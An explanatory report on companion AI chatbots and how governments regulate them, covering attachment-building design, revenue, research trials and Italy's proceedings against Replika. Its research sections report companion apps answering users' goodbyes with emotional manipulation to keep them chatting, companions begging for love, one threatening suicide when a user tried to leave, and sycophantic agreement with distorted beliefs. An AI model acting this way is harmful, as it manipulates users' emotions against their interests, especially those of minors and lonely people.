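# Government policy on companion AI

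## What companion chatbots are and the ways a state can regulate them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with a user, either because its maker designed it to or because the user has come to treat it that way. The user may regard it as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist a user's attempts to leave, adds mentor and family member to these roles. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to produce plausible replies. Chatbots for work and search use the same kind of model.

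The market for companion apps grew quickly, and laws followed. Replika, one of the older apps, gained half a million downloads in April 2020, early in the pandemic. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted a dozen American states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. China's Interim Measures, national rules on human-like AI interaction services, took effect on 15 July 2026.

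### Dedicated apps and general-purpose chatbots

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) defines companion chatbots as those that users customise into a partner-like avatar and that companies market for friendship, emotional support or romance. Replika gives each user a single character, while Character.AI offers a large library of them, many written by users. The Chinese company MiniMax also offers a range of virtual characters on Xingye, which it runs abroad as Talkie.

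ChatGPT and Doubao, an assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance, are general-purpose chatbots, but some people confide in them. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places Replika and ChatGPT at different points on a spectrum between companionship and assistance. It reviews earlier research which found that people tend to treat conversations with assistants as transactions and keep a clear boundary between themselves and the software. However, a growing body of research on how people actually use assistants shows that this boundary is weakening.

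Companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, according to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), so a companion differs from an assistant in its "relational purpose" and the configuration that serves it. An inspector who looked only at the model probably couldn't tell which type it was. The company creates the difference through the instructions it gives the model, the records it keeps about the user, the avatar and the advertising.

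### How a product produces attachment

The first ingredient is a stable persona. The developer or the user writes a description of a character, with a name, a temperament and a past. The software gives the model that description each time it generates a reply, which keeps the character's voice consistent from day to day. Rauh and colleagues walked through five popular apps on factory-reset phones and found several ways of creating a persona. Nomi prompts users for free-text descriptions. Paradot gives each character a job, a city, tastes and a photo gallery. Replika shows an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish.

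A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so a companion app saves earlier conversations, or facts extracted from them, and feeds the relevant ones back to the model later. If a user mentions a job interview on Monday, the character can ask about it on Wednesday. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's memory features and "diary" together reinforce the illusion that the character carries on with its life while the app is closed. Memory also makes an app harder to leave, since a user who moves to a rival has to start again with a character that knows nothing about them.

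Companion chatbots also express empathy. The model generates sympathetic language because its training text is full of it and because developers tune it to be warm. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) write that people come to attribute human qualities to a chatbot through its emotional responsiveness, cues in its language and displays of memory. They also built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, without telling them at first that it followed a conversational strategy. When Day kept pressing on one subject, for instance by asking for more about how an event had felt, participants had a stronger sense that it had intentions of its own, and some felt pushed. One concluded that it had "a mind of its own". The group was small, and the study measured perception, not dependence. Still, the participants chatted for only about 75 hours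 in total, or some three and a half hours each, so it does not seem to take very heavy use for people to feel they are dealing with another mind.

A companion is also available at any hour and will discuss the same subject for as long as the user wants. Yun and colleagues cite surveys in which people describe these systems as nonjudgmental "safe spaces" for things they would hesitate to tell another person. Companions and general-purpose chatbots both tend to endorse what a user has just said, which researchers call sycophancy. This agreement makes companions even more comfortable to confide in. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that companions can also endorse a user's distorted beliefs.

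Finally, the product prompts the user to come back. The techniques in the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined would be familiar to anyone who has played a free mobile game:

- Linky sets tasks that change daily, offers slot-machine mini-games and shows unprompted messages from characters the user has never spoken to.
- HiWaifu answers the closing of one chat with a pop-up that suggests similar characters.
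- Several of the apps award levels for continued use.

Other prompts appear within the conversation. In 2025 work discussed by Rauh and colleagues, De Freitas and two co-authors observed "manipulative goodbyes", in which the character responds to a user's goodbye with an emotional appeal.

These features reinforce one another. A sympathetic reply encourages users to disclose more, and the chatbot stores what they disclose and uses it to make later replies more personal. Notifications can also draw on this stored information. None of these features is unique to companion chatbots, and a general-purpose chatbot with memory switched on and a friendly default tone already has most of them.

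### How companies earn money from it

MiniMax gave an unusually clear view of the business in a draft listing document for the Hong Kong Stock Exchange. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and Xingye together had an average of 20.05 million monthly users, and 1.39 million people paid at least once. Revenue came to $18.75 million:

| Source of revenue, January to September 2025 | US$ million | Share |
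|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 11.2 | 60% |
| Subscriptions | 6.6 | 35% |
| One-off top-ups | 1.0 | 5% |

That works out to roughly ten cents a month per monthly user. At that rate, a company needs many users who return often. MiniMax records advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, and it told investors that it expected this income to keep contributing as its user base and "engagement levels" grew. HiWaifu ties advertising directly to use by playing a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

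Subscriptions create a somewhat different incentive. Once a customer has paid a flat monthly fee, each further conversation only adds to the company's computing bill. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) described this pressure after Character.ai sought court protection from its creditors in October 2026. A company that sells subscriptions earns more when customers renew, and attachment is a strong reason to renew. Small top-ups tie income to use again. Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, charges 25 yuan a month and also sells paid story chapters and a virtual currency, "cat food", at one yuan per hundred units. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In the first quarter of 2026 Maoxiang earned more than any other generative AI app on Apple's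 Chinese store, including Doubao, although it has one to two million active users in most months and Doubao has more than 200 million a day.

Companies treat time spent as a measure of success. Before the bankruptcy, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said its 20 million monthly users averaged 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared this with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. 虎嗅网 reported that the company had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy. Maoxiang's users average only 14.8 minutes.

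### How many people use them

The best recent figures for adults come from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. About half used chatbots. One in ten had turned to them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Both uses were far more common among adults under 30, at 20% and 7%, than among those 65 and over, at 2% and 1% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

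Other surveys give far higher numbers. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. National differences can hardly explain a gap that large, so the surveys probably measured different things.

Figures for minors also need careful reading. In July 2025 newspapers reported that nearly three in four American teenagers had used AI companions, as in The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025). The number came from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media. It found that 72% had tried a companion at least once and 52% were regular users, but only 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or practising conversation. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View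 AI* (2026), which measured use by purpose instead of by product, found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The newest survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), includes younger children. It covered 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is a little under a third of all the children surveyed. Among AI users, the share who had done so rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. Asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. A quarter of those who had confided in AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. Boys may be more open than girls to friendship with a chatbot. In Digital Wellness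 Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 46% of American boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend.

Much of this probably takes place outside dedicated apps. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, and the published answers included no companion app. In China, if one Doubao user in a hundred treated it as a companion, that would be two million people a day, about as many as Maoxiang reaches in a good month.

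### The options open to a state

The lightest measures add a notice without otherwise changing the product. A disclosure rule requires the provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and some laws also require a disclosure reminder at intervals. A break reminder appears after a set period of continuous use and suggests that the user stop for a while.

Under a crisis protocol, the provider must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm in conversations and responding to them, usually by referring the user to a crisis service. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve American state laws require both disclosure and a crisis protocol.

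Age limits bar minors from a product or from parts of it, such as sexual content or romantic role-play. They depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, such as checking documents or estimating age from a face or behaviour. Some laws add parental controls over privacy settings and screen time.

A legislature can directly ban design features that foster attachment, such as points and rewards for time spent or replies that discourage a child from seeking help from adults. Data rules affect attachment less directly, by restricting what data a provider may collect, how long it may keep the data and what it may use the data for. Because a companion's memory consists of what users have confided to it, a strict data rule can change the product considerably.

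A state may also want more evidence before it decides. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report concerns general-purpose AI, but the problem is just as acute for companion chatbots, because the conversation logs that would show their effects belong to the companies. Three instruments help a state obtain such evidence. A safety assessment is the provider's own formal review of its risks and safeguards, which some laws require it to submit to a regulator. In an audit, someone independent of the provider checks the product or the provider's claims about it. An information order legally requires a company to tell a regulator how its product works and what it knows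 of the product's effects.

Under liability, the state leaves the design to the company but makes it pay for the harm it causes. Injured people can sue through ordinary claims such as negligence, or under a statute that gives them a private right of action, which lets them enforce it in court themselves. Prohibition is the most drastic option. A government can ban all companion chatbots, ban them only for minors, or order a single service to stop until it complies.

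### Why the legal definition matters

For any of these measures to apply, a law has to define which products it covers. Suppose a sixteen-year-old talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night about her day, and the app stores what she tells it. A test based on purpose, which covers products the company designed or marketed to sustain a relationship, includes Replika but probably not her chatbot. A test based on what the software can do includes both.

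Most of the twelve US laws that Tobey and colleagues compared apply only to chatbots that show human-like features and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Five states use a broader test that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

A purpose test gives companies a reason to describe their products differently, and the descriptions already vary. MiniMax presents Talkie and Xingye to investors as an "entertainment platform", although people use them to talk to emotionally responsive characters. A capability test is harder to evade but covers much software that nobody would think of as a friend, from homework tutors to customer-service bots. Legislators then have to exempt some of these products, and all twelve laws except Hawaii's exempt business chatbots or narrow functions such as a limited feature in a video game. Neither test depends on how people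 use the product, which is what makes the sixteen-year-old's chatbot a companion. A provider might be able to identify that use from her conversation history, but only by reading it closely, which a data rule might forbid.

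## What studies show about benefit, dependence and harm

The case for any of these measures depends on how companion chatbots affect their users. Researchers have studied this mainly through randomised trials and observational studies. In a randomised trial, they assign people by chance to different conditions, so a later difference between the groups most likely comes from the condition. In an observational study, they record what people do of their own accord, which is closer to real life but doesn't establish the cause. The trials so far have lasted a few weeks and involved adults who mostly use chatbots lightly. The heaviest users appear mainly in observational studies.

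### Trials lasting several weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

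The differences between groups were small. Voice users ended the month an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users, on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also a little less dependent. These estimates are not purely experimental, because they hold daily time with the chatbot constant and the voice versions led people to spend more time with it.

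Participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much time to spend. Even the heaviest users averaged under 28 minutes a day, and the mean was 5.3, whereas Character.AI's chief executive said its users averaged 80. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either ChatGPT or the season could explain the fall.

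Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report another outcome from the same trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned daily personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among those who chose their own topics, and negligible among those assigned impersonal ones. Because the trial assigned topics at random, the conversations probably caused the shift, though a stated preference may not match what people later do. ChatGPT had not been set up as a companion for the trial, so Shi and colleagues want regulation to cover general-purpose chatbots, where someone who asks for help with a tense email can end up confiding in the software.

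The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial in which they varied the chatbot's warmth directly (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. This one controlled relationship-seeking behaviour: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers made five versions and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Each person talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy debates. Another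 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of warm versions scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over the month. Attachment was strongest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, rather than at the maximum of 1. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models on the same warmth scale, the median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, and warmth was rising from year to year.

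Giving the model access to earlier chats had less effect than the design of companion apps would suggest. Users clearly noticed the memory, but it changed few outcomes. Warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory.

Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.) People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy group had improved while the personal group stayed level, but this evidence is weaker because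 people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less as the weeks passed but felt sadder about parting from it, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants. One additional person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version of the chatbot rather than policy with a cold one. The pattern is based on two trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks, not a diagnosis, and many people with a cold chatbot showed it too.

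In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change.

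An effect of 0.10 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. Most participants were not companion users, since 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, which may explain the result.

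The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

### Relief after a conversation

Shorter experiments have found more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three co-authors had people talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. However, the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, so part of the decline seems to have come from taking part in a study. The analysis also excluded people who didn't complete all seven days, and they may have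 enjoyed the chats less than those who did.

The benefit of a companion depends largely on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it covers, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than daily texting with a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness-oriented companion had better wellbeing than those without it.

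These findings are compatible with the British trial, because a person can feel less lonely every evening without being less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt better just after a warm conversation, but this effect shrank over the month and did not appear in the measures of mental health.

### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the "manipulative goodbyes" mentioned earlier. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

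They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it implied that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

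| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. Flourish's score shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them. The test does not show why the other apps so often tried to delay users. A company might have instructed its model to do so, the model might have been imitating clingy characters in its training text, or a user might have written the character to be clingy.

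De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a farewell keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion chatbot built for the study for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, which drew a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

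The participants hadn't used the chatbot before, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye, so the exact numbers won't carry over to someone who has used Replika for a year. The experiment also measured time in minutes and did not measure harm. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid those tactics.

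For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, while aged 18 to 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Some described companions that begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample was small and recruited largely through online communities, so the study can show that these things happen but not how often.

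### Forum posts, donated chats and company logs

Observational studies reach people whom no trial would recruit. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions. They sorted the chatbots into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and checked each account for six signs of behavioural addiction. People whose chatbot acted as a romantic partner often described using it to manage their mood (38%) and feeling strongly attached to it (15%). Disruption to offline life appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If further research confirms this pattern, a law aimed only at romantic role-play would miss a substantial part of the problem.

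These percentages are not rates of addiction among users, even though the dataset is large. People tend to post when something has gone very well or very badly, and less often about ordinary use. Over 60% of the posts came from the Replika community. Agarwal and colleagues included posts from the much larger Character.AI community only if other members had scored them highly, which favours dramatic stories. They also inferred signs of addiction from the text, without examining anyone. Posts like these are useful for discovering kinds of benefit and harm, including some that a questionnaire would not cover.

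*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found at least one behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63.2% of conversations. Visible harm appeared in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained an overreliance behaviour, so a long conversation could easily be included in the 63.2% because of a few lines. Donors also chose what to share and may well have held back the worst.

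Transcripts can also show gradual changes in a chatbot's behavior. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it set boundaries or referred users elsewhere more and more often. A safety test that checks one reply at a time would not detect these changes.

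Companies hold the most complete usage records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines the MIT and OpenAI trial with an analysis of ChatGPT traffic. Most sampled users had neutral or practical conversations, while emotional ones were concentrated among a small group of very heavy users. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

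For a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people a week. This is an estimate of attachment, which is not the same as harm, and it is fragile because small errors can badly distort a count of something rare. If the detection software wrongly flags one ordinary user in a thousand, about a million of the 1.5 million are false alarms. The software could also miss people who are attached but rarely talk about it. The weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total, since the same people may show up every week or new ones may keep replacing them.

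OpenAI's 0.15% figure also doesn't carry over to dedicated companion apps. Applied to the 20 million monthly users that Character.AI once reported, it would give 30,000 people, which is almost certainly too low for a product that people open to talk to a character. The 0.15% from OpenAI, the 23% from the British trial and the 63.2% from donated chats are all described as dependence, but they measure different things in different populations, so a regulator that quotes one of them needs to include its definition.

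### Why heavy users can be lonelier without the chatbot causing it

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy users can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are lonely, and half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others use the chatbot heavily. Then 150 of the 220 heavy users (68%) are lonely, compared with 150 of the 780 light users (19%). A survey would find that heavy users are more than three times as likely to be lonely.

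Now suppose that the chatbot ends loneliness for a third of the lonely heavy users. Then 100 of the 220 heavy users, or 45%, are still lonely. That is more than double the share among light users, so a helpful product can look harmful in a survey.

A third factor can also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Bereavement, illness or a move to a new city may leave someone with fewer people to talk to and more empty evenings. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it, as Fang and colleagues did. That accounts for differences that already existed, but not for a participant whose relationship ends in the second week and who then spends more time with the chatbot.

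The same caution applies to studies with more elaborate designs. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) found increases in several kinds of adverse psychological expression among companion users, using a quasi-experimental analysis, which imitates a trial without assigning people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less human contact and, through it, lower wellbeing. This explanation is plausible, and the trial by Zhao and colleagues points in the same direction for general-purpose assistants. But people may also turn to a companion after withdrawing from others, or loneliness could lead to use that then deepens it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people who already rely on a companion use it, over months rather than weeks.

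### Minors

The trials described above studied adults, so the evidence is thinnest for minors, the group that legislators worry about most. The surveys described earlier show how many teenagers use companions and what they use them for, but not how that use affects them.

The most detailed accounts again come from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) narrowed 895,600 posts to 3,930 that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort, a place to explore their identity and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described attachment they could not control, lost friendships and trouble at school. Some felt guilt towards the chatbot, or grief when it changed, although they knew it was artificial. This is relevant to disclosure rules, which are based on the assumption that knowing a chatbot is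 an AI protects the user.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts with search terms for attachment, distress and overuse, so such posts were bound to be overrepresented. A smaller problem is that an AI classifier inferred the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of teachers and parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, it was right about 95% of those it labelled as teenage, but it missed a quarter of the posts that should have had that label.

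Companion AI probably affects adolescents differently from adults, because adolescents are still learning how to handle disagreement and intimacy. A chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees gives them little practice at either. But a shy fifteen-year-old might also use one to rehearse a conversation and then have it with a real person. No trial has yet shown which happens more often.

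### Lawsuits and press reports

Several families have sued chatbot companies after the death of a child, and their cases have shaped the public debate more than any research trial. These cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, which would require counting everyone harmed and all users. Lawsuits and news stories include only the harms that a family noticed, linked to a chatbot and took to a lawyer or a journalist. Some of the reported harms may also have had other causes.

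When a chatbot has many users, some are likely to die by suicide soon after writing to it, even if it has no effect on their risk. If 10 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide each year without the chatbot, 2,000 deaths would be expected among 20 million users from that rate alone. To learn whether the chatbot raised the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.

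Individual cases provide a different kind of evidence. A single transcript can prove that a product's safeguards can fail, by showing that it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or failed to mention a crisis line. Courts can also force companies to disclose internal documents that researchers never see.

### What a regulator can rely on

The strongest evidence is about what the apps do. Their own output includes manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. A randomised experiment shows that such replies keep people talking, and the people who stayed did not enjoy the conversation more. A regulator could act on this without proving harm to anyone's health, much as consumer law treats subscriptions that are deliberately hard to cancel. The measured rates of these replies date from 2025 and the apps may have changed, but an inspector could easily repeat the test with a few new accounts.

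There is also good evidence, mainly from one large trial with a clear comparison, that a warmer style increases attachment and brings the average adult no mental health benefit over four weeks. This would justify asking a company for proof when it advertises lasting benefits to wellbeing, but not telling the public that companions damage most adults, because the trial found no such damage.

The case for including general-purpose chatbots in companion AI policy is reasonably strong, since the trials that found changes in people's preferences and loneliness both involved ChatGPT. The effect on loneliness was small and needs to be replicated before anyone bases a rule on it alone.

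No study has established how many minutes of daily use are harmful, so any time threshold in a law is a guess. Nobody outside the companies can estimate how often serious harm occurs, and an information order may be the quickest way to find out. Restrictions for minors are currently based on knowledge of adolescent development, individual cases and caution. These can be enough reason for a government to act, provided it does not present them as measured effects.

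## Italy's block of Replika and the European Union's rules

On 2 February 2023, before almost any of this research existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered Luka Inc. to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. Luka, a San Francisco company, develops and runs Replika, a companion chatbot. The app cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a block.

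The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and it lets national authorities restrict the processing of personal data, order changes and impose fines. It contains nothing about companionship or emotional dependence.

### The order of February 2023

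Garante privacy's urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied on evidence that was modest but easy to check. Journalists had tested Replika and reported replies unsuitable for children, and reviewers in the app stores had complained of sexual content. The authority examined the sign-up process and found that it asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Users who said they were minors could keep chatting.

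Replika's stated age limits were inconsistent. The two main app stores rated the app for people over 17. Luka's terms of service barred children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. Luka later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. These include the person's consent and the need to perform a contract with that person. Replika's privacy policy did not make clear which basis applied to which use. The Garante added that a contract could not be the basis for using children's data, because minors in Italy cannot legally enter into a contract for a service that collects so much of their information. Since Replika did not separate children from adults, the Garante applied the block to every user in Italy.

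The Garante also raised a concern beyond privacy. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and find love, and the Garante thought a product that affects people's moods could increase the risk to those who were emotionally fragile. It cited no research for this and did not later treat it as a separate infringement.

The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases that gives the full board thirty days to ratify such a measure. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. On 3 March Luka reported that it had blocked the app and the website in Italy.

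A block like this depends on the provider's cooperation. When the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind it removed the app from Italian app stores but said they had no technical means of blocking access from Italy, according to the Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026).

### From six conditions to a fine

Luka asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the block, and the two sides met at a hearing on 31 May. On 22 June 2023 the authority suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to:

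- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the app had turned away could not simply type in another date of birth;
- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, such as deletion;
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18;
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

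None of these conditions concerned attachment, time spent in the app or what the character could say to an adult.

Luka replied in July that it had complied. In February 2024 the Garante nonetheless opened formal proceedings over the app as it stood on the day of the block. Luka did not answer the charges or ask for a hearing. The proceedings ended with Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which found three groups of infringements.

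The first concerned the legal basis. Luka had mentioned contract and consent without linking either to a particular use of data, and its policy gave no basis for using data to develop its language model. The company later produced an impact assessment that discussed legal bases, but it was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had settled the question before the block.

The second was the privacy policy. It was available only in English, didn't specify how long Luka kept data, and could mislead readers about whether their data went to the United States. It also told children under 13 not to submit data, but didn't make clear that the service excluded everyone under 18.

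The third was the lack of age checks, which the Garante treated partly as a breach of data minimisation, the rule that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said Replika was for adults, so it didn't need children's data, yet it had done nothing to avoid collecting it. However, the Garante dropped its charge that Luka had broken the rules on children's consent, because the service was officially closed to minors.

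The published decision leaves out the amount of the fine, but the Garante gave it as €5 million in a press release of 19 May 2025. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, lists the same figure.

Before deciding, the authority's technicians also tested the age checks that Luka had added since the block. They found three weaknesses:

- A user could get past the age gate with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in the profile settings and keep access.
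- The cooling-off period lasted 24 hours, but a user browsing in incognito mode could get around it with a different email address.
- The software that was supposed to spot minors from their messages reacted only when a user stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then merely asked them to confirm that they were an adult.

The Garante gave Luka thirty days to fix these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy. The tests show why an inspector should try an age check instead of relying on the company's description of it. The gate, cooling-off period and language analysis that Luka described in its 2023 letters all existed in some form, but a moderately determined fourteen-year-old could still have got in.

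### The second inquiry and the appeal

Along with the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of personal data the company used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced names with codes.

Luka had already given part of an answer in May 2023, when it said that it improved the model using "reactions" such as a like or dislike, users' ratings of conversations, and short snippets of chat for context. It said it removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. By that account, the training data was no longer personal, but a snippet about a rare illness or a divorce can sometimes identify someone without naming them. Cleaning the data also means processing the original chats, which needs a legal basis. Luka relied on "legitimate interest", which requires a company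 to weigh its interest against its users' rights. The Garante noted in 2025 that Luka's impact assessment contained no such weighing, but it left the substance of the issue to the new inquiry.

Luka has challenged its fine in court and asked for the decision to be suspended during the appeal, according to the 2025 annual report, which records no ruling on either the appeal or the request. No judgment or result from the second inquiry seems to have become public since.

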